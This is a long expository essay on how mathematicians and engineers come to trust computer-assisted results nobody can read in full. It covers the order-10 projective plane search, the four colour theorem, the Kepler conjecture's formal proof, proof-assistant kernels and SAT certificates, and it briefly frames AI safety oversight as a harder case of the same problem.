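# Trusting results humans cannot check directly: computer-assisted proofs, chip verification and engine analysis

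## What it means for a result to be beyond human checking

Mathematicians, engineers and chess players all rely on machine-produced results that no person can check step by step. A well-known example is the result that no projective plane of order 10 exists. A projective plane of order n consists of n² + n + 1 points and equally many lines, arranged so that any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. A plane of order 10 would therefore have 111 points and 111 lines, and could be written as a 111-by-111 grid with a 1 wherever a line passes through a point and a 0 everywhere else. Mathematicians can build a plane for every order that is a power of a prime number (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on). Theory rules out order 6, and 10 is the first order that theory leaves open.

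In 1989 Clement Lam, a computer scientist at Concordia University in Montreal, and his colleagues Thiel and Swiercz completed a computer search for a projective plane of order 10 and found none. The search took about 3,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer, spread over two years, Science News reported, and some mathematicians remained sceptical. Lam considered the outcome closer to an experimental result than to a definitive proof, but mathematicians still use it. The Bruck-Ryser-Chowla theorem gives conditions that certain symmetrical arrangements must meet, and Lam's *The Search for a Finite Projective Plane of Order 10* notes that the result ended the hope that any arrangement meeting those conditions would exist. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, calls the order-10 result his favourite example of an important fact without a surveyable proof, one that a competent person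 can read and check in full.

Judging whether an advanced AI system is safe is a harder version of the same problem. The system may do work that its overseers cannot follow, and much of the evidence for its safety may come from other machines. People have dealt with machine results they cannot check for about fifty years, and their successes and failures are the obvious place to look for precedents.

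### Why a result can escape checking

The simplest obstacle is length. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is impossible, and the computer-generated proof fills 200 terabytes, which Paulson calls the largest proof ever. At one byte per character and 3,000 characters per page, it would run to roughly 67 billion pages and take more than 120,000 years to read at a page a minute without sleep. A person can at most sample it. Many other proofs have not been read but could be, a distinction Gamburd (2026) draws in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. When he wrote, nobody was publicly known to have read in full the 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's software agents produced in September 2026, though presumably somebody could.

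Sometimes there is no proof to read because the result came from a computer search that recorded only its outcome. Lam's team narrowed the order-10 problem to 45 possible starting blocks, extended these into 639,624 essentially different larger blocks, and had the computer try to complete every one. A person checking one block a day would need about 1,750 years. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) point out in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* that neither the 1989 search nor a repetition in 2011 produced anything an outsider could verify. An outsider could only read the program or run it again.

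Even a short result can also be beyond human checking if the judgement behind it exceeds human skill. A strong chess program gives a single number for how good a position is for one side. Gamburd quotes the mathematician Peter Sarnak as saying that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, gives no explanation of its guesses that a human could understand. A grandmaster can disagree with the number, but the program plays better, so the grandmaster is more likely to be wrong.

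### Tymoczko's argument and the replies to it

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof needed a computer to work through almost two thousand cases. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that such proofs make mathematical knowledge partly empirical, and that this was the first theorem mathematicians know a posteriori (partly from experience) rather than a priori (by reasoning alone). Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his reasoning. Traditionally, a proof convinces mathematicians, and they can survey it and in principle write it out in formal logic. The four colour proof convinces them, but nobody can survey it, because checking the computer's part would take longer than a lifetime. Mathematicians must instead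 trust the computer, and their trust rests on what Tymoczko called "a complex set of empirical factors".

Tymoczko divided the empirical factors in two, as Mélès (2024) sets out in *Tymoczko après Coq*. First, the machine has to do what its makers intend, and the evidence for that comes from engineering and physics, much as it does for an electron microscope. Second, the program has to do what its programmers intend, but in 1979 computer science had no general method for establishing this, and a bug could go unnoticed for years. If Tymoczko was right, four common beliefs about mathematics needed revision: that people know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it uses proofs and never experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

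Part of the trouble with the argument is the word "survey". Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses it both for taking in a proof at a glance and for verifying it line by line. They borrow the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see that steps of this kind, if correct, are sufficient to prove the theorem. A mathematician who follows the strategy of the four colour proof and the reason for its case list can have global surveyability without being able to check each step. The idea that a proof should be surveyable is older than computers, and Wittgenstein had already asked for it. According to Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, he meant that people must be able to recognise and reproduce it as the same proof, though it need not be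 short or easy.

Several replies defended the a priori status of the theorem. Paul Teller argued in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. In his view, a student who cannot follow a good mathematician's argument is still looking at a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is anyone looking at a computer's. Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them, but he also introduced a new category between conjecture and theorem, which looks like a concession. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Tyler Burge later maintained that the computer's output gives a warrant for belief whose force does not depend on experience.

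Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that the four colour proof was not new in kind, because any proof that contains a calculation has an empirical ingredient, whether a person or a machine does the calculation. In Mélès's summary of this view, surveying a proof even adds to the empirical part, since every fresh check is one more piece of testimony. The four colour proof also required investigating about ten thousand small portions of maps by hand, and Paulson recalls that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this. He remarks that people worried about errors in the code, but nobody seemed bothered about errors in the hand work. Proofs done without a computer raise the same issue. Hardly anyone can have read the whole classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Science described it as a 10,000-page project by many authors that was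 complete, "sort of", in 1980 and needed completing again more than two decades later.

The critics have the stronger case on the history, since mathematicians were trusting unread work long before 1976. Tymoczko's practical worry still applies, though. Two people who check the same page of arithmetic tend to make mistakes in different places, whereas a faulty program makes the same mistake on every run, so rerunning it is nearly useless as a check on the programmer. Appel's answer, which Secco and Pereira quote, was that a doubtful reader could write a separate program, enter the same inputs and compare the results, which he called an "easily replicable proof".

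The logician Dag Prawitz took a middle position: he agreed with Tymoczko that knowledge of the theorem is a posteriori, and added that a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. That seems right, and it shifts the question from what type of knowledge this is to how good the grounds for it are. *What is a Theorem?* (2017) argues that the grounds, at least for trusting the hardware, are ordinary scientific induction. Modern computers have followed their instructions correctly so often that it is reasonable to expect them to do so again.

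Better grounds of this kind do not provide everything that a readable proof does. As Enayat notes, a proof can certify that a conclusion follows without making clear why it holds. That explanation matters for pleasure and method, but also for reliability, because someone who understands why a theorem is true might notice that its statement is slightly wrong, which a program that only checks steps cannot do.

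### Finding an answer and checking it

Much of the reliance on machines depends on answers that are far easier to check than to find. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,633 could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would find the first factor, 89, on the twenty-fourth division. Someone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication still takes a computer well under a second, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover the factors in any practical time. A person can therefore accept the factors from a source they have no reason to trust.

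The difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it is smaller when the answer is "there is none". If Lam's program had found a plane of order 10, anyone could have checked it by hand by confirming that each of the 6,105 pairs of rows and 6,105 pairs of columns shares exactly one 1. At a minute per pair, that would take about five working weeks. There is no such compact evidence for the absence of a plane, because a convincing argument has to rule out every possibility.

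SAT solvers, however, can produce such accounts. Given a long list of yes-or-no constraints, a SAT solver either finds a way to satisfy them all or produces a proof that none exists. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) applied one to a single part of the order-10 question. The search took about 30 hours on a desktop machine and produced a proof of about 1 terabyte. No human will read a proof that long, but a separate and much simpler program can check it line by line. The reader therefore no longer has to trust the search, whereas a chess program's number comes with no comparable proof to check.

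### What a check covers

That terabyte is a certificate, which is extra output from a computation that lets a simpler program confirm the result without repeating the search. An itemised restaurant bill serves the same purpose, since a guest can check the total by adding up the lines without having watched the waiter take the order.

A specification is the precise statement of what a program, chip or proof should establish, and a certificate can only confirm that the specification has been met. A joiner who builds a wardrobe exactly to the drawing has met the specification even if the customer measured the alcove wrongly and the wardrobe does not fit. In the order-10 work, the corresponding risk is that the geometry was translated incorrectly into yes-or-no constraints. Bright and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates will convince only a reader who first trusts that translation.

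The encoding belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For the order-10 result, the trusted base also includes the program that checks the certificates, the computer it runs on, and a 1974 theorem by Carter that has no formal proof (one written so that a program can check every inference against fixed logical rules). Careful design can shrink a trusted base. For example, Bright and colleagues used a software library to recognise when two partial grids differed only in the order of their rows and columns, but they described a way to verify the certificates without trusting the library's output.

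Carter's theorem also illustrates common-cause failure, in which one source of error makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket, for example, will both fail in a power cut. The 1989 search and the SAT-based work used different programs on different machines three decades apart, but both started from Carter's result, so a mistake in it would undermine both.

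When someone must decide whether to put a system into use, engineers often gather all of this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The owner of a fairground ride might argue to an inspector that it is safe for a certain load and wind speed, and attach the strength calculations, test runs and maintenance log. The argument holds only for that use, so the owner would need a new one for a heavier car or a stronger wind.

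### Four ways of earning trust

People have come to rely on results they cannot check themselves in four ways, usually in combination. They ask for a proof and run it through a checker simple enough to trust. They have people and programs look for faults, and gain confidence when a long search finds few. They have a separate team redo the work using its own methods. They also believe a source because it has been right in the many cases where the truth later came out.

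The result that no projective plane of order 10 exists has been checked in three ways. A 2011 search repeated the 1989 one, and later work by Bright and colleagues used SAT solvers to produce certificates. They chose widely tested solvers partly because custom-written search code is hard to make both fast and correct. They also compared their count of the intermediate blocks with those from 1989 and 2011, and all three counts differed. None of the searches found a plane, so the result stands. But a program that skips cases by mistake can also find nothing, so the agreement between the first two searches was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

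## From referees to formal proof: the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Nobody proved the search programs for the order-10 problem correct, but mathematicians have gone further with the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Both were originally proved with computer assistance, in proofs that no referee could check in full, and both now have formal proofs. The four colour theorem also had an earlier, entirely human proof, which was wrong.

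### Kempe's false proof

Alfred Kempe, a barrister and amateur mathematician, published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879. He supposed the theorem was false and considered a minimal counterexample, which is a map with as few countries as possible that needs at least five colours. Every map with fewer countries can then be coloured with four. If Kempe could always extend a four-colouring of a smaller map to the counterexample, he would have a contradiction.

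He needed a country with few neighbours, and a counting argument shows that every map has one. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. By Euler's formula, the number of corners minus the number of borders plus the number of countries is 2, counting the area outside the map as a country. The average country therefore has 6 − 12/F borders, where F is the number of countries. This is less than six, so some country has at most five neighbours.

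If the country has three or fewer neighbours, Kempe could remove it, colour the rest of the map, and put it back in a colour its neighbours do not use. Four neighbours can use all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the country. Kempe took the red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it through only red and green countries, which mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring. If the chain does not contain the green neighbour, the swap frees red for the middle country. If it does, the chain and the middle country form a closed loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain containing the blue neighbour frees blue.

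When a country has five neighbours, one colour appears twice among them, and Kempe had to make two colour swaps in a row. He missed that the first swap can change the chain the second one relies on. In 1890 Percy Heawood found a map on which this happens. The proof had stood for eleven years, even though mathematicians could check every step by hand. *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (Rutherford, 2026) recounts that Kempe had become a fellow of the Royal Society in the meantime. Heawood salvaged a proof that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later credited Kempe with most of the basic ideas behind the correct proof.

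### How the four colour proof works

The correct proof keeps Kempe's plan but looks at larger patches of the map. A configuration is a small group of countries together with the ring of countries around it. It is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every minimal counterexample must contain at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, no minimal counterexample can exist, and the theorem is true. Kempe's set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. It was unavoidable, but he had not shown that the five-neighbour case was reducible.

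Testing a configuration for reducibility is mechanical. In the basic version, one lists every way of colouring the ring and checks whether each colouring extends to the countries inside, either directly or after some Kempe swaps. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four five-sided countries, surrounded by a ring of six, is reducible. The number of cases grows geometrically with the size of the ring, and Gonthier's *Formal Proof* puts it at about 20 million for a ring of 14.

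Mathematicians show that a set is unavoidable by discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch of Germany published in 1969. Each country receives a charge of six minus its number of neighbours. By Euler's formula the charges always add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between neighbouring countries without changing the total. Some country must therefore end with a positive charge, and the rules limit what its surroundings can look like.

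Rutherford gives a small example in which every country has at least five neighbours, and each country with exactly five gives 1/5 of a unit of charge to every neighbour that has seven or more. Somewhere, a five-neighbour country must touch a country with five or six neighbours. If none did, every five-neighbour country would give away its whole charge and end at zero. Countries with six neighbours start and end at zero. A country with seven starts at −1. It can touch at most three five-neighbour countries, because no two of those would be adjacent, so it receives at most 3/5 and stays negative. Countries with more neighbours start even lower and also stay negative. No country would end with a positive charge, yet the total is 12, so one of the two pairs (five-five or five-six) is unavoidable. Showing that both pairs are reducible would prove the theorem, but mathematicians cannot do this,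 and Appel and Haken needed hundreds of discharging rules and much larger configurations.

Appel and Haken tuned those rules and worked through the resulting cases by hand. With John Koch, they then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check that each configuration was reducible. Rutherford gives the number of configurations in the 1976 proof as 1,936. The counts of 1,834 and 1,478 that also circulate probably come from later versions of the list with redundant cases removed, but it is uncertain which version each belongs to.

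### Doubts, corrections and a simpler proof

In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier separates two complaints about the 1976 proof. Some mathematicians wanted an argument that explained why such a simple statement was true, but the proof relied on programs written in IBM assembly language. Others shared Tymoczko's worry about bugs and found it hard to say exactly how a program relates to a theorem. The manual analysis was also hard to verify and contained small errors.

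Few people tried to check the proof. Ulrich Schmidt, at RWTH Aachen, worked through about 40 per cent of the first of its two parts and found an error in the procedure, which Appel and Haken explained and corrected in a 1989 book. According to Rutherford, the hand-checked parts contained more errors than the machine-checked ones, all of them repairable.

Haken did not worry much about individual mistakes. According to a recollection in the blog post *the four color theorem* (2009), he said that if one of the configurations turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find another to replace it. This would fix an isolated mistake but not a fault in the reducibility program itself, which could affect hundreds of configurations, including the replacements.

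A separate proof is better protection. Frank Allaire produced one in late 1977, also using a computer, but with stronger discharging and less machine time. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues announced a simpler computer proof in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (1996) and published it in full as *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997). They kept Appel and Haken's general approach but cut the set to 633 configurations. They also used a computer for the discharging analysis, so programs now did both large case analyses. The code was less than 3,000 lines of C, which other people could read and rerun. In Gonthier's view, this proof and the 1989 book cleared up most doubts about the theorem's truth. Some mathematicians regard the 1997 proof as the first complete one.

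*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) proves that the number of separate places where a large map can be simplified grows in proportion to the map's size, whereas earlier proofs guaranteed only one. This leads to a much faster way of colouring maps. The result also implies the original theorem, so its proof is a further test of the approach.

### Gonthier's formal proof

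In 2000 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, set out to prove that part of the 1990s code was correct. He succeeded, but his result depended on whether he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. To address this, he formalised the whole theorem, both the written argument and the programs, in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), finishing in 2005. Each program's specification became an intermediate step that Coq checked against the rest of the argument.

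The proof runs to more than 60,000 lines. Gonthier claims that a sceptical reader needs to review only about 200 of them, which define the real numbers, maps, regions and adjacency and state the theorem. Coq checks the rest, and each inference must finally pass a check by its small proof kernel.

Those 200 lines need careful checking. If countries that touch only at a corner counted as adjacent, the theorem would be false. Four squares meeting at a point would all be adjacent to one another and to the area around them, so the map would need five colours. That mistake would show up, because nobody could complete the proof. An overly strict definition is more dangerous. If no two countries ever counted as adjacent, Coq would accept a proof that four colours are enough, but the result would be worthless. Gonthier dealt with one risk of this kind explicitly. His theorem covers any number system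 that satisfies certain axioms for the real numbers. If no such system existed, the theorem would apply to nothing, so he constructed one.

The reader still has to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built it. Gonthier points out that none of these is specific to the four colour theorem and that people constantly test all of them on other jobs. This is a good answer to the worry about custom programs. It is a weaker answer to the worry about a bug in a rarely used part of Coq, and this proof relied unusually heavily on Coq's ability to run long computations as part of a proof. Coq can write out the logical steps for a separate program to check, but it leaves out the computations, so the separate program has to redo them.

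### Kepler's conjecture and its twelve referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. There were faulty human proofs of this conjecture too. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed to have proved it, but the mathematician Thomas Hales published counterexamples to his argument. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998.

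Like the four colour proof, Hales's proof reduces an infinite problem to a finite list. He divided space into cells so that any denser packing would be detectable from the arrangement of a single ball and its immediate neighbours. He described each possible arrangement by a network of points and lines, and a computer listed every network that a counterexample could produce, known as the "tame" graphs. He then had to show that no actual set of balls could match any of them.

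For each graph, a match would have to satisfy a system of inequalities. The computer replaced these with simpler, linear ones and showed that the linear ones contradict each other. For example, x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 cannot all hold. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding it to the first eliminates y and gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts the third. The multipliers, which can take a sophisticated program to find, serve as a certificate of the contradiction.

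The proof also needed about a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables. For these, Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, to show that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x between 1 and 2, one could calculate each term's range separately. This gives a range of −0.11 to 1.22, which includes negative numbers and so doesn't prove the claim. Using the function's slope and curvature as well narrows the range to between 0.108 and 0.927, which does prove it. When even this method fails, the program divides the range of x into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

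Hales's own programs came to more than 50,000 lines in several languages. Ferguson's came to 137,000 lines of C, though with much repetition. *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who did most of the reviewing in a seminar at Eötvös University over three years. They checked many specific assertions and found each one essentially correct. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, the editor told Hales that the referees had made an unprecedented effort but were only 99 per cent certain, and had been unable to check the code. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2022) writes more bluntly that the referees became exhausted and quit.

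The figure of 99 per cent described how convinced the referees were. Nobody measured it, and spot checks alone could not have justified it. Even if a random sample of 300 assertions contained no mistakes, one in every hundred could still be wrong, which in a proof of this size could mean dozens of errors. The referees' confidence must have rested largely on their understanding of the overall strategy.

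The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006. With the shortened version, the editors issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. They warned that the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line" and said that they would instead examine how the authors had guarded against error, so referees would judge working methods as well as the proof. Hales and Ferguson, for example, had each written separate code for the inequalities and compared results.

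### Flyspeck

Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent certainty, so in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. The Flyspeck team declared it complete on 10 August 2014. The project took an estimated 20 years of work and about half a million lines, with large groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe four parts in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

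| Part | Proof assistant | Scale | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mathematics | HOL Light | about 300 pages | about 5 hours |
| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs, found among about 2 billion | a few hours |
| Linear systems | HOL Light | 43,078 systems | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | more than 23,000 pieces | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The nonlinear inequalities took so long because HOL Light derived the result of every calculation from logical rules instead of using the processor's fast built-in arithmetic for decimals. A group at Radboud University later repeated this part on its own machines and got identical results.

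Hales and colleagues proved that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of ball centres within distance r of the origin is at most πr³/√18 + cr². The term with c allows for balls near the edge and matters less as r grows. A small slip could have made this statement worthless too. If c could depend on r, every packing would satisfy the statement, because one could choose a large enough c for each r. They gave auditors some help in checking for such slips by proving basic facts about their definitions, for example that squaring their square root of a number gives back that number.

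Formalisation also exposed problems in the published proof. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, by Hales, Harrison and colleagues, describes the most serious one. The original argument assumed that one could always slide groups of balls around until certain regions became simple polygons, but it overlooked the possibility that another ball might be in the way. Hales, not a proof assistant, found this gap while writing out the proof in more detail for formalisation. The revision takes about 13 pages to show that no ball ever gets in the way. Most of the other corrections were small, such as a constant that should have been 0.02274 instead of 0.2274, but one lemma needed a new argument and new computer calculations.

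The referees had only glanced at the more than 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs. When Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalised this part, they confirmed that the original list was complete, though nearly half of its 5,128 graphs were duplicates or did not belong. The formalisation also uncovered a bug in the Java program. The original calculation never reached the faulty code, but the bug made an early draft of the revised proof miss two graphs, each a possible counterexample that nobody would have ruled out.

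### What Hales thinks the formal proof settled

Hales regards the Kepler conjecture as proved, and says that at least three groups have checked every part of the formal proof: his own team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Mark Adams also exported the main part to another proof assistant, HOL Zero, which confirmed it. Flyspeck verified a different proof from the one Hales and Ferguson published. Hales had rewritten the argument around a way of dividing space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and had replaced all the original nonlinear inequalities. The formal proof therefore establishes the theorem without showing that the 1998 argument or its code was free of errors.

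Hales calls one step the "weakest link" in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Isabelle proved that the list of tame graphs is complete, but the rest of the proof is in HOL Light, which cannot read Isabelle's proofs. Someone translated the statement by hand, and HOL Light accepts the translation as an unproved assumption. The risk is probably small, because the step involves no mathematical reasoning and both systems took the list from the same file. But formal proof should eliminate clerical steps like this one. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced a more automated translation, and tests suggest that HOL Light could redo the classification in about 3,000 hours of computing. Nobody had finished the job when Hales wrote in 2022.

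Hales also regrets some of the ways the team worked. The formal proof's definition of a planar graph comes from a program he wrote around 1993 without verification in mind, and he describes proving things about it as very unpleasant. The team also had to keep the readable text and the formal version consistent by hand. If he started again, he would want software to generate the formal text from the readable one.

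### What changed people's minds

Many people accepted the four colour theorem before there was any good reason to. Rutherford heard it taught as fact in a geography lesson in autumn 1976, a few months after the proof was announced. People had accepted Kempe's earlier proof just as easily, and it turned out to be wrong, so acceptance is poor evidence that a proof is right.

Mathematicians came to trust the proof of the four colour theorem mostly because it was simplified and repeated. By Gonthier's account, most doubts had gone before he began his formal proof, and he took on the project mainly to find out what a modern proof assistant could do. His formal proof addressed the remaining risk of mistakes in the hand arguments and the special-purpose code.

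Formal checking mattered more for the Kepler conjecture, because no rival team had produced a shorter proof. Marchal seemed to have one in 2007, but his calculations were incomplete and he withdrew the claim. The referees were convinced enough for Hales's proof to be published, but Hales was dissatisfied, and the formal proof removed most of the remaining doubt. Simplification helped here too, because Marchal's division of space made the written part short enough to formalise. These are largely the judgements of Gonthier and Hales, who built the formal proofs and had reason to value them.

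Formal checking has not made either theorem easy to understand. Thomas, who developed the simpler proof of the four colour theorem with three colleagues, still describes the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Formal checking has not overturned either result. The errors in both computer proofs were repairable, partly because Haken could swap one configuration for another and Hales had enormous freedom in choosing his inequalities. Kempe had only one argument for a country with five neighbours, and when it failed, mathematicians needed 86 years to replace it.

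## How a small proof checker can stand in for a human reader

The formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture together run to more than half a million lines. Mathematicians can accept them without reading them because much smaller programs, the proof kernels of Coq, HOL Light and Isabelle, checked the inferences. A doubtful reader can study the kernel instead of the proof, and only has to do so once, however many proofs the kernel checks.

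This only works if the kernel is short. J Moore, who co-wrote an early prover called NQTHM, once said that anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked would do better to read the proofs, because the program was longer than all of them together. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) reports that this was true until Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### How a proof assistant divides the work

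People who use a proof assistant seldom write out individual inferences. They type commands called tactics, which mean something like "simplify this" or "try each case", and a program searches for the missing steps. Another program, the elaborator, translates the user's notation into the formulas of the underlying logic. These programs are long and change often, and some contain bugs.

The kernel is much simpler. One typical rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". To apply it, the kernel only has to check that the A in the first statement is the same formula as the second statement. If a tactic produces a step that breaks the rules, the kernel rejects it. A contributor to the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* explains that tactics have therefore never belonged to the trusted base.

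A checker can reject a valid proof or accept an invalid one, and the second mistake is much worse. In a May 2025 discussion of what a secure checker for the proof assistant Lean would need, Rute (2025) was willing to tolerate a few wrong rejections but no wrong acceptances.

### The LCF design and the de Bruijn criterion

There are two main ways to make sure that the kernel checks every proof. One comes from Robin Milner, a British computer scientist. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran in 1972 on a computer that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than 1 megabyte of memory. Complete proofs quickly filled that memory (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*).

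Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, avoided storing proof steps. He and his colleagues wrote it around a new programming language, ML, in which every value has a type, such as "number" or "text", and the language rejects any program that uses a value as the wrong type. Edinburgh LCF added a type called "thm", for theorem, and only the functions inside the kernel could create values of that type. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes two existing theorems, confirms that they fit together and returns a new one. However complicated a tactic is, it can only obtain a theorem by calling these functions. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the promise in the system's 1979 preface that "all values of type thm must be theorems". The program can then discard the steps that led to a theorem, because its type is good evidence that it was proved.

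Under the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, the proof assistant writes out the whole low-level proof as data, called a proof object, and a separate program checks it. For Paulson, the main attraction is that someone who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker, and then needs to trust only their own work and the logic. Writing such a checker is realistic. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers for Lean, listed 36 entries in late November 2026. Some were variants of one another, but people had written checkers in languages as unlikely as COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

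The LCF design saves memory, but a later sceptic has no proof to inspect and must rerun the original program. This is less of a drawback in practice, because an LCF kernel could build a proof object even though it never does. Paulson (2022), in *Memories*, borrows Talia Ringer's phrase "ephemeral proof objects" to describe this. All theorems come from one small section of the kernel's code, so Adams could export the Kepler proof from HOL Light to HOL Zero.

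Rocq and Lean produce proof objects but normally check them with a built-in kernel that runs alongside the user's own code. In Rocq, a user can corrupt the program's memory, and a forum contributor says that "all bets are off" after that. Running a separate checker on a saved proof object avoids this problem.

Another advantage of a small kernel is that people can prove things about it. Slides from the ITP School (2023) give Milawa and Candle as examples of provers simple enough for this.

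### How a SAT certificate works

SAT solvers also separate searching from checking. A solver works on a list of clauses, each of which is a set of options joined by "or", and at least one option in every clause must be true. Here is a list of four clauses with two unknowns:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

No choice of a and b satisfies all four clauses. With two unknowns, a person can try all four combinations, but 1,000 unknowns have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The solver therefore produces a list of extra clauses, each easy to justify from the ones before it. Here the certificate needs only two lines. The first is the clause "b", and the second is the empty clause, which can never be true because it has no options.

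To check the first line, the checker assumes the opposite, "not b", and looks for clauses with only one option left. Clause 1 requires a or b, and b is false, so a must be true. But then clause 2 fails, because "not a" and b are both false. This contradiction means b must be true, so the checker adds it to the list as clause 5.

The second line needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes b true, which rules out "not b" in clause 3, so a must be true. Both options in clause 4 are now false, leaving an empty clause. The original four clauses therefore cannot all be true.

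Computer scientists call this unit propagation. It resembles filling in a sudoku square that has only one possible digit, and it never involves a guess. The checker only follows the lines it receives, but the solver had to discover that b was a useful clause to add, and on a hard problem it may explore many dead ends first.

The usual format for these certificates, DRAT, also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs. The solver can add some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as they cannot turn a solvable list into an unsolvable one. For example, it can introduce a new unknown, c, as shorthand for "a and b".

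### Two proofs that no person could read

The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is a certificate of this kind. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer to whether the positive integers can be coloured with two colours so that no triple is all one colour. In 2008, Cooper and Poirel found such a colouring for the numbers up to 1,344. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) settled the question in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) reports that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

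The encoding uses one unknown per number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of these numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone can rebuild the full proof and check it.

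*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a stricter check done soon afterwards, in which researchers rebuilt the proof and ran it through a checker that they had formally proved correct. The proof splits the problem into a million cases, so they first had to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, which took 12 minutes. Rebuilding the proof took 508 processor-days, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608.

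Checking took about five times as much computing as rebuilding the proof, so the common justification for certificates, that answers are easier to check than to find, did not hold here, at least in machine time. The certificate was useful because it gave people a simpler program to trust. The checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

The Schur number five problem led to an even larger proof. It asks for the largest n such that the numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without a + b = c for any three numbers of the same colour (a and b may be equal). A person can solve the two-colour version in a minute. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. The answer for two colours is therefore 4.

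For five colours the answer is 160. The proof takes up more than 2 petabytes, ten times as much as the triples proof. *Schur Number Five* (2017) reports that checking it took a little more than 36 processor-years. The checking program had itself been formally proved correct in ACL2, a prover that grew out of NQTHM. ACL2 lacks the tiny kernel of an LCF-style prover, but the extra proof still helps, because a bug in the checker would now go unnoticed only if ACL2 had also failed to catch it.

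*Schur Number Five* concludes that highly trustworthy systems can now validate SAT solver results of any size. This is true of the refutation itself, if someone can pay for the computing.

### What a reader still has to trust

After a kernel has accepted a proof, four things remain in the trusted base:

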